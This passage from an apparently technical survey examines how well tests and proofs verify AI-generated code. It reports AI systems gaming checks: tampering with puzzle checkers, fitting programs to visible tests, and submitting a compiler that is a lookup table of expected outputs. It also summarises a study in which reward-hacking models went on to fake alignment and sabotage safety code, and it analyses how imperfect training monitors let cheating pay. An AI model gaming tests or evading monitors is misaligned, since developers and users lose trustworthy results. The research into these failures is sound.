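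Such patches were the most common failure. In 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the crash and then failed, the system had put a check just before the crashing line without fixing the cause. An earlier benchmark includes another example, from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the mruby compiler should pack them into a list, but in one situation it didn't, and the program crashed when it later tried to read the list. An AI system's patch checked for a list at the point of the crash, in the code for changing part of a string. Similar assignments to part of an array still crashed because the compiler still made the same mistake.

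Patches that delete functionality have also passed a project's own tests. One system stopped a crash caused by an overflow in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, by removing the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet report similar results from the security company 1Password in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities disclosed in spring 2026, too recently for either model to have seen the fixes. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the bug and introduced no wrong behaviour. Few patches succeeded, and some of the failed ones added checks that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause. The same two models graded the patches. With only six bugs, all chosen for their complexity, the study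 provides little evidence about ordinary ones.

### Wrong behaviour and unwanted code

Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, may reject a patch that behaves correctly because it duplicates an existing function, ignores the project's conventions, or changes more than the issue called for. These faults don't make the program's outputs wrong, so a patch rejected for them isn't a false positive of the tests.

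In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that had passed the tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Their reasons included poor code quality as well as faulty behaviour, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many passing patches were wrong. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, also grades changes by whether a maintainer would merge them.

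In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to approximate such a review with automatic tools. They took 212 small commits (recorded changes) from eight C projects and asked GPT-4o and two smaller models that run on a local computer to write the changed function from the developers' description. We can infer little about the best current systems from these three models. The researchers checked each result with a static analyser, which inspects code without running it, before running the project's tests.

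The tests could run on 98 to 143 of the commits, depending on the model, and the code passed on 71.8% to 86.7% of those. The analyser also found 9 to 18 places per model where the code might use an invalid pointer, which can crash a program. Unlike a badly chosen name, such a fault affects how the program behaves, but a reviewer reading the code may notice both.

Some published figures combine patches that behave wrongly with patches that only depart from what the developers wanted. Le and colleagues explain that developers' tests may check coding conventions and intended design as well as whether the bug is gone. Their 32.7% is therefore the share of patches that didn't do what the developers wanted, and the share with wrong behaviour could be smaller. Wang, Pradel and Liu separated the two groups by reading the patches in their sample. Of the patches that behaved differently from the human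 fix, 27% did so because they changed more behaviour than the fix did. These extra changes may be mistakes, or they may only go beyond what was asked for.

### The human fix as the standard

Most of these audits assume that the human fix is right and that a correct patch would behave the same way. Either assumption can fail. One of the commits that Chong and colleagues used adds a function to jansson, a library for the data format JSON. Its description says it returns the number of elements in an object, or 0 if its input isn't an object. The human version returned −1 in that case, which the caller would receive as a huge positive number because the function's result can't be negative. All three models wrote code to return 0, as the description says, though their versions failed anyway because they used names that didn't exist in the project. An audit that compared outputs with the human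 version would have marked a function that correctly returned 0 as wrong.

Tests generated from a human fix can also require behaviour that is specific to that fix and unnecessary for correctness. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks before reporting results and found such tests in 53 of them. The team revised or removed those tests. Any that it missed would make the 19.8% figure too high.

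Shen and colleagues checked their reference fixes more carefully than most. They read the human fix for every task, dropped the fixes that didn't remove the cause of the bug, and removed unrelated changes from the rest. They also reviewed all 18 Codex patches that had failed only because their output differed from the corrected human fix's, and found that none had properly fixed the bug. So with a carefully checked reference, a difference in output was a reliable sign of error, at least for security bugs in C and C++.

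Human judgement also has limits. Wang, Pradel and Liu's figure of 28.6% comes from a sample of 77 differing patches. The 95% confidence interval for all such patches is about 20% to 39%, and their estimate of 11% depends on this figure. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers and agents reviewed the same tasks, but their counts of broken tasks differed by 49. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its conclusions but no verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't check who was right.

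An audit can also miss wrong patches, because it tests only a finite sample of inputs. Shen and colleagues read patches that had passed all of their checks and found that about 7% of those from each of two systems still left part of the bug's cause in place.

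## Tests as a training reward and as a filter

Developers use tests not only to grade finished programs but also to reward a model during training, to select programs for training data, and to pick which of many attempts to give a user.

### One group of eight

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a task and writes a group of programs, here eight.
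2. The harness runs the tests and gives each program a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it fails any.
3. The training algorithm works out each program's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. A common algorithm, GRPO, also divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that programs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

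Suppose one of the eight programs is correct, two are wrong but pass the tests, and five are wrong and fail. The average reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is 0.48.

| Programs | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the tests caught every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | 1 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| 2 wrong, passing | 1 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| 5 wrong, failing | 0 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

All three passing programs get the same positive update, so training reinforces two wrong programs along with the correct one. The correct program also gets only half the update it would have had if it were the only one in the group to pass.

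In a one-off evaluation, the same eight verdicts would give a score of 37.5% instead of the correct 12.5%, but this error would not make the next eight programs worse.

False negatives can push the model away from the right answer. If the tests rejected the correct program too, its advantage would be −0.58, while the two wrong programs that passed would get +1.73 each. If no program could pass the tests, all eight rewards would equal the average, so training on them would waste computing time without changing the model.

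### Where the training ends up

Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor and makes failing programs less likely. Correct and wrong passing programs then stay in a ratio of 1 to 2. As the pass rate rises from 37.5% to 100%, the share of correct programs rises from 12.5% to 33%. It then stops rising, because all the advantages are zero when every program passes.

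In this idealised case, final accuracy equals the share of passing programs that were correct before training, which is one minus the false discovery rate. Training on weak tests can therefore improve a model a good deal. The pass rate would rise throughout, so the model's developers would need other tests to notice that accuracy had stopped at a third.

In real training, the same parameters produce every program, so the effect of rewarding wrong programs that pass depends on whether they have something in common that the model can learn. If they don't, their rewards act like random noise. Suppose the tests pass a share f of wrong programs and reject a share g of correct ones. The average reward is then 1 − g for a correct program and f for a wrong one, a difference of 1 − f − g. With f at 20% and g at 10%, the difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so training still favours correct programs, but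 with a weaker signal. It would stop favouring them only if f and g added up to 1.

If the same mistake or trick passes the tests on many different tasks, training rewards it repeatedly. The trick may be easier to learn than writing correct programs, which have to be worked out afresh for each task, and accuracy can then fall below where it started. The average false-positive rate does not distinguish these repeated errors, which misdirect training, from errors that differ between tasks, which slow it.

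### Training the same model on better tests

Three of the teams that built stronger test suites for contest problems also trained models on them. Each team used LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, to compare its model with the same starting model trained on weaker tests.

| Starting model | Measured on | Before training | Trained on weaker tests | Trained on stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
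| Qwen2.5-32B | Medium problems, one attempt | – | 78.6% (CodeContests) | 81.2% (CodeContests+) |
| Qwen3-4B | 105 problems, one attempt | 38.5% | 37.0% (TACO) | 39.4% (HardTests) |
| Qwen3-4B | The same, ten attempts | 56.2% | 57.1% (TACO) | 64.8% (HardTests) |
| Qwen3-4B | 287 problems, one attempt | 42.5% | 43.9% (CodeContests+) | 46.7% (CodeContests++) |

Stronger tests give better results in every row, but mostly by a little. Wang and colleagues saw their largest gain on medium problems, with gains of 0.7 points on easy problems and 1.1 on hard ones. The last row adds up the three difficulty levels that Shi and colleagues report separately, for a total of 134 problems solved instead of 126. The clearest difference is in the results of He and colleagues with ten attempts, where the model trained on HardTests solved 68 of the 105 problems and the one trained on TACO solved 60.

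Not all of this is due to false positives. The CodeContests and TACO tests also reject more correct programs than the suites they were compared with, and Wang and colleagues kept only problems on which their new tests do well at both accepting correct programs and rejecting incorrect ones. The comparison by Shi and colleagues best isolates the effect of false positives, because the attacks they added barely changed how many correct programs pass. The false-positive rate on contestants' submissions fell from about 14% to 4%, and the model solved eight more problems out of 287, though some of that gain could be due to chance.

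Training on weak tests may also make a model worse. After training on TACO, the model did slightly worse with one attempt than before. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, training on the older tests lowered the number of medium problems solved from 43 to 40 out of 68, while training on the stronger tests raised it to 45. Differences of two or three problems are too small to show whether weak tests do harm.

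Instead of adding tests, developers can discard tasks whose tests are bad. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes such a filter. For each software task, an AI agent explores the project and judges whether the description is clear and whether the tests check what it asks for. When judging the tests, the best version of the agent approved 87% of the tasks that people had labeled well matched, and 76% of the tasks it approved were well matched. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three SWE-bench versions and left them about the same on the third. Tasks that the model never solved were more often bad, so a zero pass rate may be due more to the tests than to the difficulty of the task.

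### Choosing programs to learn from

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples. Tests can filter these examples so that only passing programs remain. He et al. took about 5,000 problems on which Qwen3-4B had written both passing and failing programs, and fine-tuned three copies of the model on its own answers.

| Answers used for fine-tuning | One attempt | Ten attempts |
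|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| One that passed, per problem | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| One that failed, per problem | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| One at random, per problem | 32.8% | 57.1% |

Passing answers were better training data than failing ones. But when allowed one attempt per problem, all three copies did worse after training, and the copy trained on random answers did worse than the one trained only on failures. If only the correctness of the training answers mattered, the random copy should have scored between the other two. Differences of a point or two on these 105 problems are probably not worth explaining.

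Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, studied the filter on a larger scale and found that it can be too strict. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 generated programs, plus a fixed set of other data, and varied only how they chose the programs. A language model wrote both the programs and the tests.

Better tests improved the trained model. When the test writer could see a candidate solution and target its weaknesses, the model scored 3 points higher than one trained with tests written from the description alone. Asking for tests that at least one of several candidates fails added another point. With tests of the same quality, requiring programs to pass two instead of one added 3 points, but requiring three or four made the model worse, and the programs that remained came from easier problems. Accepting programs that passed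 60% to 80% of their tests usually worked better than requiring them to pass every test.

Faulty tests can explain that last result, so it isn't an argument against correctness. When Gureja and colleagues had programmers examine the tests for 300 Python programs, only 21% of the suites were both correct and complete. Another 54% were correct but left cases out. Of the programs that had failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by the junior programmers. When tests are this unreliable, each additional test may reject a correct program. This presumably affects harder problems most, because a model is more likely to get their expected outputs wrong.

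Two further experiments fit this reading. Lowering the threshold to 70% lowered the score by half a point with the simplest tests and raised it by a point with better tests. When Gureja and colleagues held the problems fixed, training on solutions that passed 85% of their tests on average gave a score 3 points higher than training on solutions that passed 5%.

Extending this tolerance to reinforcement learning would be risky. A wrong program that passes the filter in fine-tuning remains one example among 70,000, but in reinforcement learning the model generates the next batch itself, and a wrong program that passed the tests will appear in that batch more often.

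### When the shortcut takes over

The two stages can also combine badly. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles, such as making 13 from 2, 3 and 7. A model could pass either by solving the puzzle or by interfering with the files that define and check it. Earning a reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. A separate exact checker, not used for the reward, recorded whether the model had really solved the puzzle.

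Of eight small models trained directly on the pass-or-fail reward, only two learned to exploit a loophole in it. The other six got better at the puzzles, although they could have used the loophole throughout training. This is good evidence that training can work despite a flawed reward, at least while a model rarely finds the flaw.

Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on 15,599 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, having kept every answer that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did without being asked when it couldn't find a solution. After the same reinforcement learning as before, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96% of puzzles.

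So a filter with a false discovery rate of 1.2% was enough to ruin the model. The ratio of cheating to solving rose instead of staying the same as in the idealised calculation above, most likely because one trick works on every puzzle while each solution has to be found separately. But Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated when given the same examples, and the cheating rate of some smaller models stayed below 20%.

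The habit of fitting programs to tests carried over to ordinary programming. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues showed each model up to three tests per problem. They had another language model look for programs fitted to those tests, for example by copying expected values into the code, and calculated what share of the programs that passed the visible tests were fitted to them.

| Model | Before training | After both stages |
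|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |

For a third model, Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. The puzzles had not taught the models to copy expected values, so the models seem to have learned something more general than one trick. These shares exclude genuine attempts that pass the visible tests but are still wrong, so they are not false discovery rates. The judge's verdicts agreed only moderately to substantially with people's, and all the models are small by current standards.

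Larger models do this too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong et al., 2025) uses tasks with deliberately incorrect tests, so a program can pass only by departing from the task, and every pass is a false positive. Khalifa and colleagues report that leading models cheated on up to 76% of its more realistic tasks. That rate applies to tests that a model has reason to think are wrong, and models may cheat at a different rate when an honest pass is possible.

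In November 2025, Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues published a study of Claude models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks in training. According to Khalifa and colleagues, those models went on to pretend to share their developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code written for safety research, in settings unrelated to those tasks. If this holds generally, rewarding a wrong program because it passes its tests could lead to other kinds of misbehavior as well as more wrong programs.

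### Trying again until something passes

A coding system can also use tests without any training, by having the model write programs until one passes. However many attempts this takes, the returned program is as likely to be correct as any other passing program for that task. This probability is the same as the ceiling in the idealised training calculation. If, on average, one in eight of the model's programs is correct and two in eight are wrong but pass, retrying returns a correct program a third of the time.

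When a model can solve some tasks but not others, more attempts per task can make a passing program less likely to be correct. Suppose that half of the model's programs are correct on 50 of 100 tasks, none are correct on the other 50, and each wrong program has an independent 5% chance of passing the tests.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a passing program | Of those, correct | Of those, wrong | False discovery rate |
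|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 | 25.0 | 3.8 | 13% |
| 4 | 56.7 | 45.2 | 11.5 | 20% |
| 10 | 70.0 | 47.6 | 22.4 | 32% |
| 100 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 52.1 | 52% |

The first few attempts mostly find correct programs for the easier tasks. After that, nearly every new pass is a false positive on a task the model cannot do. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best limit here is four attempts.

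Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They showed on HumanEval and MBPP that programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, so no number of retries could bring a weak model up to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. They also found that the best number of attempts can be below ten when wrong programs carry a penalty. The models they used are long out of date, but the limit on accuracy follows from arithmetic and applies to any model whose tests accept some wrong programs.

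Besides drawing fresh samples, newer systems run the tests, read the failures and revise the program, sometimes for hours. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the results of this process on 30 large tasks, ranging from a program that reads a data format to an operating system kernel. The system can see one set of tests, which mostly check each required feature separately. A held-out set checks the same features in combination. The specification requires the features to work both separately and together, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

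Nearly every system came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but the held-out scores were much lower and varied a lot. With Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, the gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 percentage points across three ways of organising the search. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were about the same.

The most extreme case was a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's Codex produced one that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, because it was just a 2,900-line table of the outputs for the visible tests. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search dropped it because the table scored higher, so selecting the candidate with the best score was enough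 to produce this result without any training.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. In a more typical failure, a database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups each worked alone. But when a query joined two tables and then grouped by a column from the second, the grouping code couldn't find that column, because the program's parts didn't share information about the tables.

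Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. A programmer who honestly tried to build the database but got the interactions wrong would show the same gap, and combinations are harder to get right. The gap is better read as a measure of how far the visible tests overstate the result, whatever the reason. The reason may not matter much to someone who relies on the program, but it does matter for choosing a remedy.

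The gap also tended to grow with program size. Among tasks whose reference program has under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points, while above 25,000 lines it reached 100. Size predicted the gap only roughly, but it makes sense that larger programs had larger gaps, since the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of features. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse as the systems kept fixing one visible failure at a time.

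### What the remedies achieved

To reduce the gap between visible and held-out scores, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. The gap shrank from 35 points to 9 for the database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The new tests helped when the system was able to make the parts work together but the earlier visible tests hadn't required it, and they gave the system more targets to fit when it lacked that ability.

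Other remedies act on the cheating itself. The table gives the largest measured effects.

| Remedy | What was counted | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cheating examples before fine-tuning | Puzzles on which the model cheated | 96% | Near 0 |
| Penalise detected cheating | Passing HumanEval programs fitted to visible tests | 38% | 15% |
| Penalise detected cheating | The same, on problems from the site LeetCode | 14% | 3% |
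| Monitor the model's actions in training | SWE-bench attempts that passed using a suspicious shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

Cleaning the data worked best in the puzzle experiments. The model hardly ever cheated afterwards, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy. Cleaning requires a reliable check of every example, but only once. That check is easy for arithmetic, but for large programs it raises the original problem of how to show that a program is correct.

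Khalifa and colleagues penalized attempts that passed the tests without solving the puzzle by lowering their reward from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.75, which is still more than the reward for failing without cheating. This brought cheating on the puzzles below 20%, and the model kept getting better at solving them. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests also stopped most of the cheating, but under the stricter wording the model stopped solving puzzles altogether, and under the milder wording its solve rate levelled off at about 40%.

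The last row comes from *The Verification Horizon*. During training on software tasks, a monitor checked the full record of the model's actions, including the commands it ran and the pages it opened, and lowered the reward when it found a suspicious pattern, such as looking up the project's own published fix. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searched new attempts for shortcuts that the monitor didn't yet detect, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to updating the check as the model changes.

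Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, 60.5% of attempts by the model trained with the monitor passed without a flagged shortcut, compared with 40.2% for the model trained without it. Counting flagged attempts, the model trained with the monitor had the lower pass rate, 61.1% compared with 68.8%, so a developer who looked only at the test results would have picked the other model.

There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, the monitor used in training also decided which passes were clean, so any shortcut it couldn't detect was counted as clean. Second, a patch copied from the project's published fix may well be correct, even though passing the tests with it doesn't show that the model can write a fix itself.

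The attempts that the Qwen Team reviewed beforehand show why a monitor could help. After the team had closed the known loopholes, attempts that interfered with the tests passed 47% of the time and those that interfered with the harness passed 41% of the time, compared with an average of 60%. Attempts that retrieved the existing solution passed 72% of the time. These rates don't show how much each shortcut helped, because models may resort to shortcuts more on hard tasks. Better tests would not have caught the copied solutions, which could pass any fair test.

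Monitors also miss some cheating. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 collection of 517 recorded attempts on which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the cheating. Suppose that in training, passing the tests gives a reward of 1, a trick always passes, and the monitor sets the reward to zero when it detects the trick. At that detection rate, the trick's average reward is still 0.37. Cheating therefore gets more reward than honest work on any task the model can solve honestly less than 37% of the time. Lowering the reward for detected cheating to −0.6 would bring the trick's average reward to about zero.

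Renewing the tests is difficult because a model rewarded for the share of programs that pass its own tests would learn to write tests that any program passes. Nunez and Najafirad therefore reward their model for writing tests that separate better programs from worse ones, where "better" means passing more of the dataset's own fixed tests. Accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 5.8 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 7.1 points for one with 14 billion.

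Those gains are measured from the starting model, so they include the effect of ordinary training on the fixed tests. The method also still judges programs only by the fixed tests, which limits how much the new tests can reduce false positives. Suppose only one program in the group fails a new test, and that program is wrong but passes every fixed test. Because the program scores among the best on the fixed tests, the new test appears to be wrong and earns no reward. This rule is reasonable, since a test with a wrong expected output would look the same, but it gives the model no reward for finding the errors that the fixed tests miss.

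Unlike the other remedies, held-out tests work only as long as they stay out of the reward. They exposed the 97% compiler at once, and choosing between the two compilers by held-out score would have kept the real one. But each such choice makes the tests slightly less reliable, because a candidate can also score highest by luck. If developers add the held-out tests to the reward, those tests effectively become visible tests, and the developers need new held-out ones.

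In *EvilGenie*, a 2025 benchmark that Zhao and colleagues describe, language models that judged the attempts recognised reward hacking better than held-out tests did. A judge can spot a table of stored answers or an edited file, whereas a held-out test detects only a wrong output. But a judge could easily find nothing suspicious in the database program, because its author wasn't cheating. Running a query that joins two tables and groups the result would expose the error immediately.

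## Proof in place of tests

Even a held-out test checks only one input, while a proof can cover every allowed input. A proof needs a formal specification, usually made up of a precondition that defines which inputs are allowed and a postcondition that defines what must be true of the output. A machine-checked proof establishes that the program meets the postcondition on every allowed input. A computer checks each step, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

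A specification for a function that sorts a list of numbers might have a precondition that allows every list and the postcondition "the output is in ascending order". A function that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification. Adding "and has the same elements as the input" to the postcondition rules that function out, but the wording needs care.

| Postcondition | A wrong program that meets it |
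|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Always returns an empty list |
| It also contains the same values as the input | Drops repeats, turning 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 |
| It also contains each value as many times as the input does | None |

A precondition can also be too narrow. If it allows only lists with at most one number, a function that returns its input unchanged meets all three postconditions.

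### Code, specification and proof

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) measured how well language models write specifications, programs and proofs. Its benchmark has 1,006 contest problems, with programs in Rust and proofs for Verus, a tool that uses an automatic solver to check Rust programs against their specifications. The team wrote all three parts by hand for the first 91 problems. For the rest, a coding agent wrote them and experts reviewed them. The contest site had to accept every program, and Verus had to accept every proof.

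This guards against specifications that demand something impossible or plainly wrong, because a program known to be correct has to meet them. It doesn't guard against weak ones, which a correct program also meets. To find those, Xie and colleagues generated an average of 246.4 ordinary test cases per problem, which ran 99.60% of the lines in the correct programs. They also made about 2,255 negative cases per problem, each pairing an allowed input with a wrong output. Many of the wrong outputs came from mutants of the correct programs.

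A complete postcondition rejects every negative case. Xie and colleagues converted 85% of the postconditions into programs they could run on these cases, and reviewed the rest by hand. They found 60 incomplete postconditions, although experts had already reviewed the specifications once. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is missing. Its postcondition allowed positions below −1, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8].

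The benchmark grades code with the ordinary tests, specifications mainly with both kinds of test, and proofs with Verus. The table shows the share of problems that each of three models, out of ten, solved on the first attempt.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code from the description | 97.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.2% | 27.2% | 22.6% |
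| Write the proof, given the other two | 13.8% | 12.5% | 12.9% |
| Write all three from the description | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's proof success rate rose from 14.5% to 48.5% when it could read the error messages and revise its proof up to ten times. Retrying a proof doesn't lead to more errors being accepted, as retrying until a program passes its tests does, because a sound checker rejects every attempted proof of a false statement.

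### Proofs by newer models

Newer models have nearly removed the difficulty of writing proofs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated VeriContest's programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems in the version it used. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof.

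One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program keeps two values, the digits still to move and the result so far, and each pass through its loop moves one digit. For 123, the pairs are (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here, it is that finishing the reversal from the current pair gives the right final answer. This is true at the start and each pass keeps it true, so when no digits are left, the result is correct. The argument does not depend on the number being 123. Opus 5.5 wrote the full proof, which also covers negative numbers and results too large to store, in about two minutes.

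Opus 5.5's 100% success rate isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 13.8%, because Opus 5.5 is a newer model and could submit each proof up to 40 times, run Lean without limit between submissions, and consult proofs it had already finished. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also gave it the benchmark's own Verus task, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The reference proofs were public by then, so the model may have seen some in training, but no earlier Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

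A model can also try to get around the checker, for example by changing the theorem, assuming what it should prove, or leaving a gap with Lean's placeholder `sorry`. Serbanuta and colleagues rejected any proof that altered the theorem or used axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. *SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in real Rust projects, has similar rules. The checker can also have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, mentions a past one in Lean and recommends extra checks on Lean code written by AI.

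These proofs are about the Lean translation, so the Rust program could still be wrong if the translation has an error. To check for such errors, Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the Rust program's. Specifications also often leave out running time. *AxDafny* (2026), a system that generates verified programs, also runs them on contest tests, where a verified program can still fail by being too slow.

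### Two programs for one sequence

Integer sequences allow a direct comparison of tests and proofs. The search for OEIS programs often accepted both a short program and a fast one for the same sequence, because both matched every listed term. In *A Mathematical Benchmark for Inductive Theorem Provers*, Gauthier, Brown and colleagues asked whether the two programs in each pair agree on every input from 0 upwards.

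Tests on the first 100 inputs refuted 2,437 of the 32,124 equations (7.6%), so at least one of the two programs in each of those equations was wrong. The other 29,687 became the benchmark. For 5,435 of these, the tests stopped early because a program took too long or its numbers grew too large.

Three automatic provers, given a minute per attempt, proved 8,215 of the equations (27.7%). These included 212 that the tests could not check on all 100 inputs. Proofs can succeed on these because they work with the formulas without computing the huge values.

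Most of the equations need induction, which means proving a statement for 0 and then that if it holds for x, it also holds for x + 1. The second step can fail even when the statement is true. In one equation, one program uses v, which starts at 1, and each later value is 10 more than five times the one before, giving 1, 15, 85. The other program uses w(x) = 7 × 5^x, giving 7, 35, 175. The equation to prove is that v(x) + 2 equals half of w(x), rounded down.

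If that holds for x, then w(x) could be either 2v(x) + 4 or 2v(x) + 5. The equation holds for x + 1 only in the second case, and nothing in it rules out the first. The proof needs a stronger statement:

v(x+1) = v(x) + 2w(x).

This is true for 0, since 15 = 1 + 14. If it holds for x, multiplying both sides by 5 and adding 10 gives the same statement for x + 1. Replacing v(x+1) with 5v(x) + 10 then gives w(x) = 2v(x) + 5, and half of that, rounded down, is v(x) + 2.

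In *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, Gauthier and Urban (2025) trained a neural network to suggest such statements, including this one. For each equation, a prover called Z3 ran for a fifth of a second on each suggestion or group of suggestions. The network then trained on the suggestions that had led to a proof, and the cycle repeated. The system proved 5,565 of the 16,197 equations that seemed to need induction, compared with 2,265 for existing provers given up to a minute. Adding proofs based on hand-written rules brought the total to 6,351.

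| Equations | Number | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Seem to need induction | 16,197 | 6,351 (39%) |
| Others | 13,490 | 5,529 (41%) |
| All | 29,687 | 11,880 (40%) |

The second row comes from the earlier paper. Both papers count proofs, and all the refutations they report came from tests.

Some of the unproved 60% may fail at an untested input, as many OEIS conjectures have. Others are probably true but need an idea that the provers didn't find in the time allowed. A few may be impossible to prove as stated because one program never finishes on some large input. The proportions are unknown. These results come from short runs of provers from 2025 or earlier, and the models that now prove every theorem in VeriContest might settle many more.

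Proving that two programs are equal doesn't show that either computes the intended sequence. For example, one of the benchmark's equations equates two programs that compute powers of 2. The short program doubles repeatedly, while the fast one computes the power for half the exponent, squares it, and doubles once more if the exponent is odd. The two agree for every exponent, but both would be wrong for the circle problem. In 2022 Gauthier and Urban planned a benchmark that would compare programs with the intended definitions, which would catch this mistake if the definitions were right.

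### Does the specification match the request?

Proving that a program meets its specification removes the doubt about untested inputs, but the specification may not state what the user wanted. That risk is greatest when a model writes both the specification and the code.

Qian, Dong and colleagues gave four models 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python (*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, 2026). Each model wrote a specification from the description and then a program to meet it. On average, 71.0% of the programs passed verification, but only 44.1% passed with a specification that covered every item on a hidden, hand-written list of requirements. So for 38% of the verified programs, the proof left out at least one listed requirement. The share of verified programs that are wrong may differ from 38%, because some of these programs may still be correct and the automatic comparison of specifications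 with the list gives no credit for clauses it can't interpret.

Improving the code without improving the specification helped little. When DeepSeek V3.2 repaired its C programs using the verifier's error messages, the number that passed verification rose from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11.

The same problem appears in real projects. *SWE-Proof* adds formal specifications to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of tasks without help and on 94.0% to 96.2% when given a correct specification. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the pass rate to 88.2%. The model did no better when it wrote its own specification. Only 56% of such specifications passed an audit by other models, and the most common fault was omitting some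 required behaviour.

A specification can also be narrow on purpose. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that the team turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, and that the proofs rule out crashes for any input of up to 64 MB. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The proofs give a far stronger guarantee than any number of fuzzing runs could, but a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers.

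A sensible postcondition can omit a lot. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that copies its input unchanged in both directions also has this property, but it compresses nothing. To rule it out, the specification would need a further requirement, such as a limit on output size for certain kinds of data.

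Reading the specification is one way to find such gaps, but it may not be much easier than reading the program. In VeriContest the median specification has 26 lines and the median program 33. The other way is to test the specification on examples. *SWE-Proof* requires that the original faulty code fail each specification, and that most mutants of the correct code fail it too. Like the negative cases in VeriContest, these examples are a finite sample of possible mistakes. If a model mistakenly writes 2^(n−1) into the specification for the circle problem, the first five test cases will not expose the error, and the model can then prove that its wrong program meets the specification.
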